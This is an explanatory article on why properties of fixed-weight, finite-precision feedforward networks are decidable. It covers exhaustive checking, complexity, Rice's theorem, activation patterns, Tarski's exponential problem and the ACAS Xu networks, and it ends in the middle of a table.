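# Deciding the properties of fixed, finite-precision feedforward neural networks

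## Networks, number formats and decision problems

Computability theory studies which problems an algorithm can solve at all. Its best-known result, proved by Alan Turing in the 1930s, is that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the run will ever finish. AI safety researchers have drawn on this and related results. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, argue that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary AI model meets a non-trivial requirement on its outputs given its inputs. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, counts undecidability among the reasons why nobody can certify alignment in general. But a theorem about all programs may not apply to a very restricted kind, such as a trained neural network with fixed weights, running on a chip that stores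 each number in 8, 16 or 32 bits. Whether undecidability has any bearing on such a network depends mostly on definitions.

### Feedforward networks

A feedforward network is a sequence of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) define a layer as a matrix of weights A, a list of biases b and an activation function f. Given an input x, the layer computes f(Ax + b), which becomes the input of the next layer. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. Work on verification usually uses the activation function ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

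Bollig gives a small network that computes the larger of two numbers. It has two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. The neurons compute ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2) and ReLU(−x2), and the output is the first plus the second minus the third. On the input (3, 5) the neurons give 0, 5 and 0, so the output is 5. On (3, −2) they give 5, 0 and 2, so the output is 3. The network works because ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) equals x2 whatever its sign, and the first neuron adds x1 − x2 when x1 is larger.

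Bollig's second network has the same shape as the first but less tidy weights, such as 0.33 and −0.1, so it is much harder to tell what it computes. It returns 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93). It seems to roughly compute the maximum of its two inputs, but three results are not enough to establish how it behaves on other inputs.

In both networks, a layer with m inputs and n neurons needs m × n multiplications, as many additions, and n applications of the activation function. Because the computation never returns to an earlier layer, the layer sizes fix the total number of operations, whatever the input. Every pass therefore ends, so the answer to Turing's question of whether a run will finish is always yes.

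### Number formats

Bollig's definition allows any real numbers as inputs, but a computer can use only a finite set of them. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) describes the two usual kinds of number format, fixed-point and floating-point.

A fixed-point format with b bits, f of them for the fraction, contains the numbers n/2^f, where n is a whole number from −2^(b−1) to 2^(b−1) − 1. With 8 bits and 4 of them for the fraction, the values run from −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 0.0625. Sums and products often fall outside this set, so the format needs a rounding rule and an overflow rule. Under rounding to the nearest value, 1.3 becomes 1.3125. The sum 7.5 + 1 overflows because 8.5 is too large for the format. Saturating arithmetic returns the largest available value, 7.9375, while wraparound arithmetic drops the bit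 that does not fit and returns −7.5. The same weights can give an acceptable output under one rule and a badly wrong one under the other, so anyone checking a network has to fix these rules first.

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Its value is ±(1 + k/2^p) × 2^E, where p is the number of fraction bits, k is a whole number from 0 to 2^p − 1 and E is the exponent. The gaps between neighbouring values grow with the size of the numbers, which lets the format cover a huge range. The common 32-bit format uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. Alsmann and colleagues include only values of the form above, which excludes even zero. Real hardware reserves some bit patterns for zero, very small numbers, plus and minus infinity, and NaN ("not a number"). A sum that is too large typically becomes infinity, and infinity minus infinity gives NaN.

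NaN complicates safety claims. Ordinary comparisons with NaN are false, so if a network outputs NaN, "the output is at most 5" and "the output is more than 5" are both false. ReLU is also ambiguous, because some implementations of max(0, NaN) return 0 and others return NaN. Whoever writes a requirement for a floating-point network has to decide whether a NaN output satisfies it.

The set of values is still finite, since infinity and NaN are bit patterns like any other. There are 2^b patterns of b bits, and several can represent the same value, as plus zero and minus zero do, so a b-bit format has at most 2^b values. A network with n inputs in that format can therefore receive at most 2^(bn) different input lists. Finiteness also requires a fixed number of inputs. A program that reads text files of any length receives its input in 8-bit pieces, but it has infinitely many possible inputs.

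A finite-precision network is a feedforward network with fixed weights in which every number has a fixed number of bits and the arithmetic, including rounding and overflow, is fully specified. A quantised network is a finite-precision network with a small number format, such as 8-bit integers, though Alsmann and colleagues use "quantised" for any finite format. Exact arithmetic is the idealisation in which the network computes with rational or real numbers and never rounds.

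### Properties and the verification problem

A property is a claim about a network's inputs and outputs that a computer can check given their values. Most properties have the form "every allowed input gives an acceptable output". Bollig lists several that matter in practice. An image classifier is robust if small changes to a picture do not change its class. A network that decides on loans is fair if two applicants who differ only in gender or ethnicity get the same decision. Two networks are equivalent on a set of inputs if they assign the same class to each input, so the smaller one can safely replace the larger.

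"The classifier recognises dogs" is not a property in this sense, because nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a dog. Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network.

Fairness compares two runs of a network, and so does robustness when the original picture can also vary. Two copies of the network side by side form one network with twice as many inputs, so the comparison can be stated as a claim about a single run of the combined network.

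The verification problem is to decide, given a network and a property, whether some allowed input violates the property in a single pass. Alsmann and colleagues state it with two sets of linear constraints, one on the input and one on the output, and ask whether some input meets the first set while its output meets the second. For a safety check, the second set describes the bad outputs. They call this problem "reachability", which in other work refers to whether a system that runs in a loop ever enters a bad state.

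One property we might check for Bollig's second network is that, for all inputs between 0 and 100, the output lies within 0.5 of the larger input. The three results above all satisfy this, with errors of about 0.05, 0.03 and 0.21. But on the input (100, 100) the network returns 99.31 in exact arithmetic, an error of 0.69. This one violation disproves the property, which the three passing tests could not have proved because they left other inputs unchecked.

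### What "decidable" means

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer can carry out step by step. A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if a single algorithm stops with the correct answer for every question in the class.

Decidability is defined for a class of problems, and the definition is empty without the word "class". For one particular network and one particular property, the answer is either yes or no. If one program always prints "yes" and another always prints "no", one of them is correct. An algorithm that answers the question therefore exists, even if nobody knows which of the two it is. The same argument "decides" any open conjecture in mathematics. The safety of one particular network is therefore trivially decidable, and it is a mistake to call the safety of any particular system undecidable, however complicated the system may be.

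(Logicians also use "undecidable" for a single statement that a given set of axioms neither proves nor refutes. For a finite-precision network this is no threat, because a full record of its runs on all inputs would itself amount to a proof or a refutation.)

A single algorithm can take any finite-precision network and any property and always stop with the right answer. It runs the network on every possible input.

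Rice's theorem is the result people most often cite against this kind of claim. Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some computable functions have it and others lack it.

Rice ruled out only a general method, and he added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." He also proved the same result for functions that return a value on every input, so a guarantee of termination is not enough to avoid the theorem. A finite-precision feedforward network has that guarantee, but it also has a finite set of inputs.

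Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to a general AI modelled as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. He grants that the safety of one fixed finite structure is decidable, though deciding it may take far too much computation. His undecidability result for finite systems concerns whether a safety statement holds in all finite structures. There are infinitely many of these, and a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 implies that no algorithm can decide this for every statement. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a self-modifying system needs this stronger guarantee because it may turn into any of a great many structures. Even if he is right, a network with fixed weights does not need it, because it remains a single structure.

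Properties can also be decidable when the set of inputs is infinite. A ReLU network in exact arithmetic has infinitely many inputs, yet Bollig shows that one algorithm decides every property that can be expressed with linear inequalities, logical connectives and quantifiers. The algorithm translates the network into a formula. Each neuron contributes the constraints that z is the weighted sum of its inputs plus the bias, and that either z ≤ 0 and the output is 0, or z > 0 and the output is z. The combined formula belongs to linear real arithmetic, a logic with a long-known decision procedure. Finiteness is a simple way to establish decidability for any activation function that the machine can compute, but it is not the only way for ReLU networks.

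### Complexity classes

A decidable problem may still take too long to solve in practice. Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, and counts an algorithm as fast if its running time is at most polynomial in that size.

NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a fast algorithm can check. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be translated quickly into it. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP, but nobody knows such an algorithm. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, with no limit on time. It contains NP.

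The certificate for the verification problem is the violating input. Alsmann and colleagues use this argument to show that the problem is in NP for finite-precision networks, since a nondeterministic algorithm can guess an input, check that it is allowed, run the network once and check the output. For Bollig's second network, confirming the violation at (100, 100) takes nine multiplications and a few additions.

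Deciding the opposite claim, that no allowed input violates the property, is a problem in co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Nobody knows a kind of short, quickly checkable proof that exists for every safe network, and most complexity theorists expect that there is none. An engineer can therefore demonstrate a fault with one run of the network, but may need a very long proof to show that it has no faults. Großmann cites work by Yao (2025) that identifies settings in which checking an AI policy against a stringent safety requirement is co-NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in co-NP.

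These labels, like decidability, apply to classes of questions, so no individual network is NP-complete, and a hard class can contain many easy members. Großmann notes that the hardness results he cites concern the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify. One of these results, which he attributes to Agarwal (2026), is that deciding a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard (at least as hard as everything in NP) for feedforward networks and undecidable for architectures that can simulate any computer program. The obstacle for feedforward networks is therefore how long an algorithm may take, whereas no algorithm exists for the other architectures.

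## Why checking every input decides every property

One short procedure decides every property of every finite-precision network. Suppose the network takes n numbers of b bits each.

1. Count from 0 to 2^(bn) − 1 in binary, and cut each count into n pieces of b bits. Each count gives one list of inputs, and together they give every list there is.
2. If the property does not allow the input, skip it.
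3. Run the network on the input.
4. Test the output. If it is unacceptable, stop and answer "no".
5. If the count runs out, answer "yes".

The procedure always stops because there are finitely many inputs, and each one takes a single forward pass and a single test, both of which finish. It answers "no" only when it has found an input that violates the property. A "yes" is also correct, because the procedure checks every possible bit pattern and would have stopped at any violation. The argument works for a network of any size and doesn't require understanding what the weights do.

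This method, called exhaustion, loops over every input, whereas Alsmann and colleagues guess a single input in their NP argument. Exhaustion can take an enormous amount of time but needs little memory, since each check can reuse the memory from the last.

Checking every bit pattern tests some values twice, such as plus zero and minus zero. This takes a little longer than skipping the duplicates, but it is safer because the two zeros can lead to different outputs. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 1 divided by plus zero is plus infinity, and 1 divided by minus zero is minus infinity.

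### The four conditions

The proof relies on four conditions: the set of inputs is finite, every forward pass ends, the arithmetic is fully specified, and a computer can test the property.

If a network accepted sequences of any length, there would be infinitely many inputs to check. The procedure would still find a violation if there was one, but it could never confirm that the property holds.

If a pass could run forever, the procedure might get stuck on one input and never reach the rest. We could avoid this by running one step of each input's pass in turn, but we would still have no general way to tell whether an unfinished pass would ever end.

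If the arithmetic is not fully specified, an input may have several possible outputs. Real hardware often leaves details unspecified, such as the order in which it adds numbers, so the answer holds only for the arithmetic the checker used.

Checking every input works only if the property is testable. Most tests are just a few comparisons, but some properties have no test. For example, suppose we read a network's output as the text of a computer program, and the property is that this program eventually stops. For any program, we can build a network that always outputs it by setting every weight to zero and putting the program's bits in the biases. An algorithm that decided this property for all networks would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. Since these networks just output a constant, the difficulty comes entirely from the property.

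### A network with sixteen inputs

Take a network whose inputs a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 3. It computes 2a − b exactly, applies ReLU and stores the result in two bits. Two bits can hold only 0 to 3, so 4, 5 and 6 overflow. Saturating arithmetic stores them all as 3, while wraparound arithmetic stores them as 0, 1 and 2.

| a | b | 2a − b | After ReLU | Stored, saturating | Stored, wraparound |
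|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
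| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The property "if a ≤ b, then the output is at most a" applies to ten of the sixteen rows. None of these rows overflows or has an output larger than a, so the property holds under both overflow rules.

The property "if a = 3, then the output is at least 3 − b" concerns the last four rows. With saturating arithmetic the output is 3 in all four, so the property holds. With wraparound arithmetic it fails at b = 0, where the network stores 6 as 2 and the property requires at least 3. It also fails at b = 1 and b = 2.

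In exact arithmetic, the formula gives an output of 6 − b when a = 3, which is always more than 3 − b. This proof does not apply to the wraparound network, which computes a different function.

### Properties that compare inputs

Some properties concern pairs of inputs. A network is monotone in a feature if raising that feature alone never lowers the output, as we might want when the feature is an applicant's income and the output is a credit score. To check such a property, the procedure lists pairs of inputs. N inputs give N² pairs, but the network needs to run only N times if there is enough memory to store all the outputs.

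Sixteen inputs give 256 ordered pairs. To check that the example network is monotone in a, we need only the 24 in which b stays the same and a increases. The 12 in which a increases by 1 are enough, because larger increases are made up of these steps, and if no step lowers the output, no larger increase does. The saturating network passes this check, but the wraparound network fails at b = 0, where raising a from 1 to 2 lowers the output from 2 to 0.

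We can check robustness the same way. We might require that changing b by 1 changes the output by at most 1. The saturating network again passes, but the wraparound network fails at a = 2, where the output jumps from 0 to 3 as b goes from 0 to 1. For robustness around one given picture, the checker only needs to compare that picture's output with the outputs for inputs close to it.

The checker decides whether two networks are equivalent by running both on every input and comparing their outputs. The saturating and wraparound networks have the same weights but give different outputs on four of the sixteen inputs, so they are not equivalent.

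The comparison can also be built into a network. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) combines conditions using extra ReLU neurons. For two outputs y and z, the method gives −ReLU(z − y) − ReLU(y − z), which is zero if the outputs are equal and negative otherwise. A tool that can only check whether one output reaches a threshold can then check equivalence. But the construction assumes exact arithmetic, and in a small format the subtraction can overflow. Checking every input avoids this problem by comparing the stored outputs directly.

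*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves similar reductions for monotonicity, a form of fairness, and non-interference, which requires that the output reveal nothing about a private part of the input. A tool that checks equivalence, or whether outputs stay within given bounds, can decide these properties without modification.

Other properties combine "there is" with "for every". A network has a backdoor if there is a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture, that produces the attacker's chosen output on every input. Exhaustion decides this with nested loops that try each possible trigger on each input. Wurm also asks whether a fault in the memory that holds the weights could make the network unsafe. In exact arithmetic this is a new kind of problem, because unknown weights multiply unknown activations, which makes the constraints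 nonlinear. Exhaustion only has more cases to check, because the stored weights are bit patterns too.

### Why Rice's theorem does not apply

Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that never return a value on some inputs. If we consider only programs that always return a value, some non-trivial properties become decidable. For example, we can decide whether a program outputs 0 on input 0 by running it once. But others stay undecidable, such as whether the program outputs 0 on every input.

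Suppose we want to know whether an arbitrary program P ever stops. We can write a second program Q that takes a whole number x, runs P for x steps, and returns 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. Q always returns a value, and it returns 0 on every input exactly when P never stops. An algorithm that could decide whether such programs always return 0 would therefore solve the halting problem.

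This argument does not work for finite-precision networks. Q has to accept arbitrarily large values of x, but a network with a single 8-bit input accepts at most 256 values. If those are the numbers 0 to 255, a network that did what Q does could show only whether P stops within 255 steps, which we can find out by running P for that many steps.

Rice's theorem does not apply to finite-precision networks because it requires a class of programs that covers every computable function, including those that return no value on some inputs. Finite-precision networks of all sizes compute only functions with finitely many inputs and a value for each, so a checker can compute the whole table of inputs and values from a network's weights.

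Checking every input works only if there are finitely many inputs and every forward pass is guaranteed to end. Without the second condition, a program that accepts only the numbers 0 to 3 could ignore its input and run an arbitrary program, so deciding whether such a program ever returns a value is as hard as the halting problem.

### Weights and programs

Checking every input also requires knowing that the object is a finite-precision network. This is easy when the object is a file that lists the layer sizes, the weights and the number format. The checker can confirm that the dimensions of the weight matrices match, and then run the network with its own code.

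Running a program on every input doesn't always settle whether it implements a given network, because the program might give the right output on every input except one and run forever on that one. If the program does implement the network, running it on every input will confirm this, because every run ends and the outputs match. But if one run keeps going, the checker may never find out whether it would have ended. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it implements a given network. The program might first run an arbitrary program P and compute the network's output only if P stops, so the algorithm would have to decide whether P stops, which is the halting problem.

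A program can also use information other than its declared inputs, such as the time, random numbers or a file saved during an earlier run. Running it once on each input then proves little, because the same input may give a different output on a later run.

This is a practical concern, since people often share trained models in Python's pickle format, which can carry arbitrary code along with the weights. The simplest remedy is to extract the weights without running that code and check them in trusted software. Another is to isolate the program from everything except its input and set a time limit. "It returns the right output within a million steps" is decidable, because the checker can stop each run after a million steps and count an unfinished run as a failure. If the machine has a fixed amount of memory, the checker can in principle detect even endless runs, though this might take enormous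 computing resources.

### ReLU networks in exact arithmetic

Bollig's translation into linear real arithmetic showed that ReLU networks are decidable even in exact arithmetic, with infinitely many possible inputs. The proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) uses a more direct method, which Alsmann and colleagues summarise.

A ReLU neuron is active if the weighted sum of its inputs is at least zero, and it then outputs that sum. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Once we fix which neurons are active, every ReLU is either the identity or the constant zero, so the network becomes a linear function. Each choice of active neurons is called an activation pattern, and a network with k ReLU neurons has at most 2^k activation patterns.

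For each pattern, we write linear constraints requiring that the input is allowed, the output is bad, and each neuron's sum has the sign that the pattern specifies. Linear programming can quickly find an input that satisfies these constraints or show that none exists. Any such input violates the property. If no pattern has one, the property holds, because every input produces some pattern and we have checked every pattern.

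Bollig's second network, which roughly computes the maximum of its two inputs, is small enough to check by hand. The property was that for inputs between 0 and 100, the output lies within 0.5 of the larger input. The network's three ReLU neurons receive the sums 0.33x1 + 0.2x2, −0.1x1 + 1.13x2 and 1.03x1 − 1.03x2. Each neuron is either active or inactive, so there are eight patterns.

Five of the eight patterns cannot occur. The first sum is never negative when both inputs are at least zero, which rules out four. The second sum is negative only if x2 is less than about 0.088 times x1. In that case x1 is larger than x2 and the third neuron is active, so the second and third neurons are never both inactive, which rules out the fifth.

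Three patterns remain. When the second neuron is active, the error is at most 0.69, whether or not the third is active, and it reaches 0.69 at (100, 100). When the second neuron is inactive, the output is 1.0783x1 − 0.9511x2 + 0.07. This exceeds the larger input, x1, by 0.0783x1 − 0.9511x2 + 0.07, which is greatest when x1 = 100 and x2 = 0. There the network returns 107.9, an error of 7.9, which is more than eleven times the error at (100, 100) and far larger than any error in the earlier tests.

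With two 32-bit inputs, checking every input could take up to 2^64 runs, while this method took eight small calculations. But the number of patterns can double with each additional neuron, so the advantage may disappear in large networks. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded. An expanded version of their paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends the pattern argument to every activation function made of straight pieces. Wurm points out that this kind of argument is a special case of Sontag's 1985 theorem about linear arithmetic, which also covers properties that alternate between "there is" and "for every".

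The method answers the question for exact arithmetic. If it finds a violation, we can run the real network on that input to check whether the violation occurs there too. If it finds none, the real network may still have one, as the wraparound example showed.

### Sigmoid, tanh and Tarski's question

Some networks use smooth activation functions, such as tanh or the sigmoid σ(x) = e^x / (e^x + 1). These have no straight pieces, so fixing a pattern does not make the network linear. We can still write the network as a formula using addition, multiplication and the exponential function. For example, y = σ(x) becomes (e^x + 1) · y = e^x.

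Whether an algorithm can decide all such formulas is an old question. In a 1951 work, Alfred Tarski proved that one algorithm decides every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, order, logical connectives and quantifiers. He also asked whether an algorithm could still decide every statement if the exponential function were added.

The question is still open. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) describes what is known about it. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that there is such an algorithm if Schanuel's conjecture is true. For real numbers, the conjecture says that if no sum of rational multiples of n numbers is zero unless every coefficient is zero, then among these numbers and their exponentials, at least n are not linked by any nonzero polynomial equation with rational coefficients. It would follow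 that e^e is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients.

Schanuel's conjecture matters here because an algorithm has to recognise when two expressions are exactly equal. Computing more digits will eventually reveal any difference between them, but it can never prove that they are equal. Roughly, the conjecture is that such equalities occur only for algebraic reasons, which an algorithm can find.

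Berarducci and Gallinaro give a new proof of the conditional result. They list axioms for the real numbers with the exponential function, including that the function equals its own derivative, and show that if the conjecture holds, these axioms prove or refute every statement. An algorithm can then go through all possible proofs until it finds one that settles the question. We could run this search today and trust any answer it gave, because the axioms are true of the real numbers, but nobody has proved that the search always stops.

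Macintyre and Wilkie also showed that the algorithm Tarski asked for exists if and only if a certain weak form of Schanuel's conjecture is true. *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (2026) describes a different weak version as proved for the complex numbers.

An algorithm for Tarski's problem would therefore decide every property of sigmoid and tanh networks that we can write with linear inequalities. Isac and colleagues also prove the converse for a larger set of functions, that an algorithm able to verify every network that uses ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the rarer function NLReLU, defined as ln(ReLU(x) + 1), would give an answer to Tarski's problem.

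The proof builds a logarithm out of activation functions. For x between 0 and 1, the inverse of the sigmoid is ln(x) − ln(1 − x), and twice the inverse of tanh is ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x). Subtracting the second from the first and adding NLReLU(x), which is ln(1 + x), gives ln(x). For x of at least 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is ln(x). A verification query can use the inverse functions because it can require an input that produces a given output. With logarithms it can also express multiplication, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The rest of the proof follows from a result of Macintyre and Wilkie.

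This converse depends on NLReLU, which few networks use. Without it, Isac and colleagues prove only the first direction, so a negative answer to Tarski's question would not show that verifying ordinary sigmoid and tanh networks is undecidable. They also cite a proof that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer. Nobody knows whether verifying deeper sigmoid networks in exact arithmetic is decidable.

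One way around the problem is to allow a tolerance. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) considers a version in which the algorithm must answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of the bad region, and "no" if every output is more than 2δ away. If the closest output is between δ and 2δ away, either answer is acceptable. The algorithm no longer has to recognise exact equality, and the problem becomes decidable for tanh, sigmoid and most other common activation functions.

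Finite precision removes the question. In an 8-bit format the sigmoid is a table with at most 256 entries, and the checker can look up each value or run the same code as the network. The checker can also handle a rule that requires the exact sigmoid value, correctly rounded. To round correctly, a program computes digits until it can tell which side of a halfway point the exact value lies on, and it would never finish if the value fell exactly on that point. This cannot happen when x is a nonzero rational, because e^x is then irrational, and so is σ(x), while every halfway point is rational. At zero the sigmoid is exactly 1/2, so the program can round it directly.

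Whether a network has a property can depend on the arithmetic. In exact arithmetic, the sigmoid is always less than 1, so every network whose output is a sigmoid has the property "the output is less than 1". In the common 32-bit format, σ(20) rounds to exactly 1, so such a network can violate it.

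## How many inputs there are, and when all of them can be checked

A network that takes n values of b bits each has 2^(n·b) possible inputs, and exhaustive checking runs the network once on each. The table shows how long this takes at a billion runs a second.

| Input | Possible inputs | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit number | 4.3 × 10^9 | 4.3 seconds |
| Five 8-bit numbers | 1.1 × 10^12 | 18 minutes |
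| Two 32-bit numbers | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |
| Five 32-bit numbers | 1.5 × 10^48 | 4.6 × 10^31 years |
| One 28 × 28 image, each pixel moved by at most one step | about 10^374 | over 10^357 years |
| Any 28 × 28 image with 8-bit pixels | about 10^1888 | over 10^1871 years |
| 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10^5000 | over 10^4983 years |

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads, and 1,000 of them make a page or two of text. The smaller of the two image counts is for a robustness check around a single image. Each of its 784 pixels can get one step darker, stay the same or get one step brighter, which gives 3^784 images (fewer if some pixels are already fully black or white).

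Other robustness checks take much less time. If the property allows any change to a single pixel of a given picture, there are only 784 × 255 = 199,920 images to check. Changing exactly two pixels gives about 20 billion images, which take 20 seconds to check. With three changed pixels, the check takes about 15 days, and with four, about 2,100 years.

No run depends on any other, so many machines can share the work. But a thousand times as many machines can handle only ten more bits of input in the same time. One machine doing a billion runs a second can check every 54-bit input in a year. A million such machines could check every 74-bit input in a year, which is enough for a network that takes nine 8-bit values or two 32-bit values.

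### Input size and network size

The total work is the number of possible inputs times the work of one run, and one run takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight. Doubling the number of weights therefore doubles the total, and so does making the input one bit longer. Making the input longer by one 32-bit number multiplies the total by about 4.3 billion.

Bollig's second network has only two inputs and nine weights, but with 32-bit inputs, checking every combination of input values would take the 585 years given in the table. For a network with a billion weights and one 32-bit input, checking every input value would take about 9 × 10^18 multiplications and additions. A machine that does 10^15 of these a second would finish in less than two and a half hours.

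In the activation-pattern method, by contrast, extra neurons add most of the computation, and an extra input only makes each linear program a little larger.

### Physical limits

Some entries in the table have too many inputs for any computer to check. *Computational capacity of the universe* (Lloyd, 2002) estimates how much computation all the matter in the universe could have done since the big bang. The estimate starts from a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, which implies that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations, such as flipping a bit, per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant.

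Lloyd calculates the energy by multiplying the density of matter, about 10^−27 kilograms per cubic metre, by c² and by the volume light could have crossed in the age of the universe, about 10^10 years. The theorem gives the number of operations per second that this energy allows. Multiplying this rate by the age of the universe gives about 10^120 operations, on at most 10^90 bits of memory. The estimate is rough, since Lloyd ignores factors such as 2π, but including gravitational energy would only double it.

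Even if running the network on an input took only one operation, 10^120 operations would be enough to check every possible input only up to a length of 398 bits. That is enough for twelve 32-bit numbers, an image of 7 × 7 pixels or 24 tokens. The last three rows of the table are far above this limit.

A network that takes five 32-bit numbers has about 10^48 possible inputs. Checking all of them is within Lloyd's limit but not possible in practice. Lloyd's deliberately high estimate is that human-made computers had performed about 2 × 10^31 operations in total by 2001. Even a million times that many would be far too few to check every input.

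On a quantum computer, Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm can find a violation among N inputs with about √N runs. The robustness check with 10^374 images would still need about 10^187 runs, which is too many to carry out.

These limits apply to methods that try inputs one at a time, but a proof can cover many inputs at once. If all the weights in a network's last layer are zero, the network gives the same output on all 10^1888 images, and anyone can see this from the weights. Solvers look for less obvious proofs of this kind.

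### Functions of one 32-bit number

Programmers already exhaustively test software that takes a single 32-bit number. The Rust programming language has a test that turns every 32-bit pattern into text and checks that Rust reads it back correctly. According to a comment in the code, this takes about an hour and would be infeasible for larger formats. The test checks only about 1.2 million patterns a second, so it takes much longer than 4.3 seconds. Debian's *exhaustive32_64.cpp* tests the fast_float library in a similar way and treats plus zero and minus zero as different.

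Other programmers test mathematical functions, including some that networks use as activation functions. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (Mikaitis, Giordano and Rizyal, 2025) measures the errors of 24 functions in that programming language. A function is correctly rounded if it always returns the value closest to the exact result, so that its error is at most half the gap between neighbouring values. Julia's tanh is correctly rounded in the 16-bit format but not in the 32-bit format. The largest error among the 24 functions in the 32-bit format was 2.4 gaps.

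For 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, these are the true worst cases. For 64-bit numbers, Mikaitis and colleagues could test only a sample, so there may be larger errors than the ones they found. They think it may be possible to test every case for functions of two 16-bit numbers, which have about 4 billion cases, but impractical for functions of two 32-bit numbers.

They also save time by skipping inputs whose results they already know. In the 16-bit format, e^x overflows above about 11.1 and rounds to zero below about −16.6, so they test only the inputs between those values. This makes sense for measuring accuracy, but a safety check would need a separate argument that the software handles the skipped inputs correctly.

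Testing every input can find errors that random testing would probably miss. *RLibm-MultiRound* (2025) presents 24 implementations of 12 functions and tests them on every input in every format from 10 to 32 bits, under four rounding rules. All 24 were correct on every input. An earlier version of the library, without the code that switches to its intended rounding rule, was wrong on about 100 inputs. If a function is wrong on 100 of its 4.3 billion inputs, a million random tests have about a 2% chance of finding any of them.

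### ACAS Xu

Few useful networks have only one input. Much of the research on verification has used the networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which have five inputs each.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the system, which takes seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advisory. The system then gives one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is needed, and the other four are left or right turns, either weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second).

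The original system uses a lookup table with a score for each advisory at each of 120 million grid points. Measurements rarely fall exactly on a grid point, so the system uses the nearest one. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, but it would have to be smaller than about 120 megabytes for use on certified aircraft computers.

Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the scores. It needed only 2.4 megabytes of storage but took 50 times as long as the table to give an advisory. They then replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until loss of vertical separation. Each has about 11,000 weights and biases and takes the other five numbers as input. Together they need about as much storage as the single network, and they run slightly faster than the table.

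As they stand, these networks take five 32-bit inputs, which give 1.5 × 10^48 cases, too many to check one by one. The versions usually studied have 300 ReLU neurons each, which allows up to 2^300, or about 10^90, activation patterns, also too many to check. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that avoids checking every input or every pattern. The paper's ten safety properties became a standard test for later solvers.

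### Rounding the inputs to a grid

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, made exhaustive checking practical for this kind of network. They round each measurement to the nearest grid point, just as the original table does, before passing it to the network. If f is the network and q is the rounding step, the new system computes f(q(x)). It has at most as many different outputs as there are grid points, however many bits x has.

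The researchers could not get the data behind the original 45 networks, so they made their own tables by modifying an open-source version of the system, and trained two networks on them. Each network covers one combination of previous advisory and time until loss of vertical separation. The grid has 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and 4 speeds for each aircraft, which gives 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 points.

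They compared exhaustion with ReluVal, a solver that works with ranges of values inside the network, on one of the ten *Reluplex* properties. Under this property, if a nearby intruder is in a certain position, the network advises a strong left turn even if the previous advisory was a weak right turn.

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
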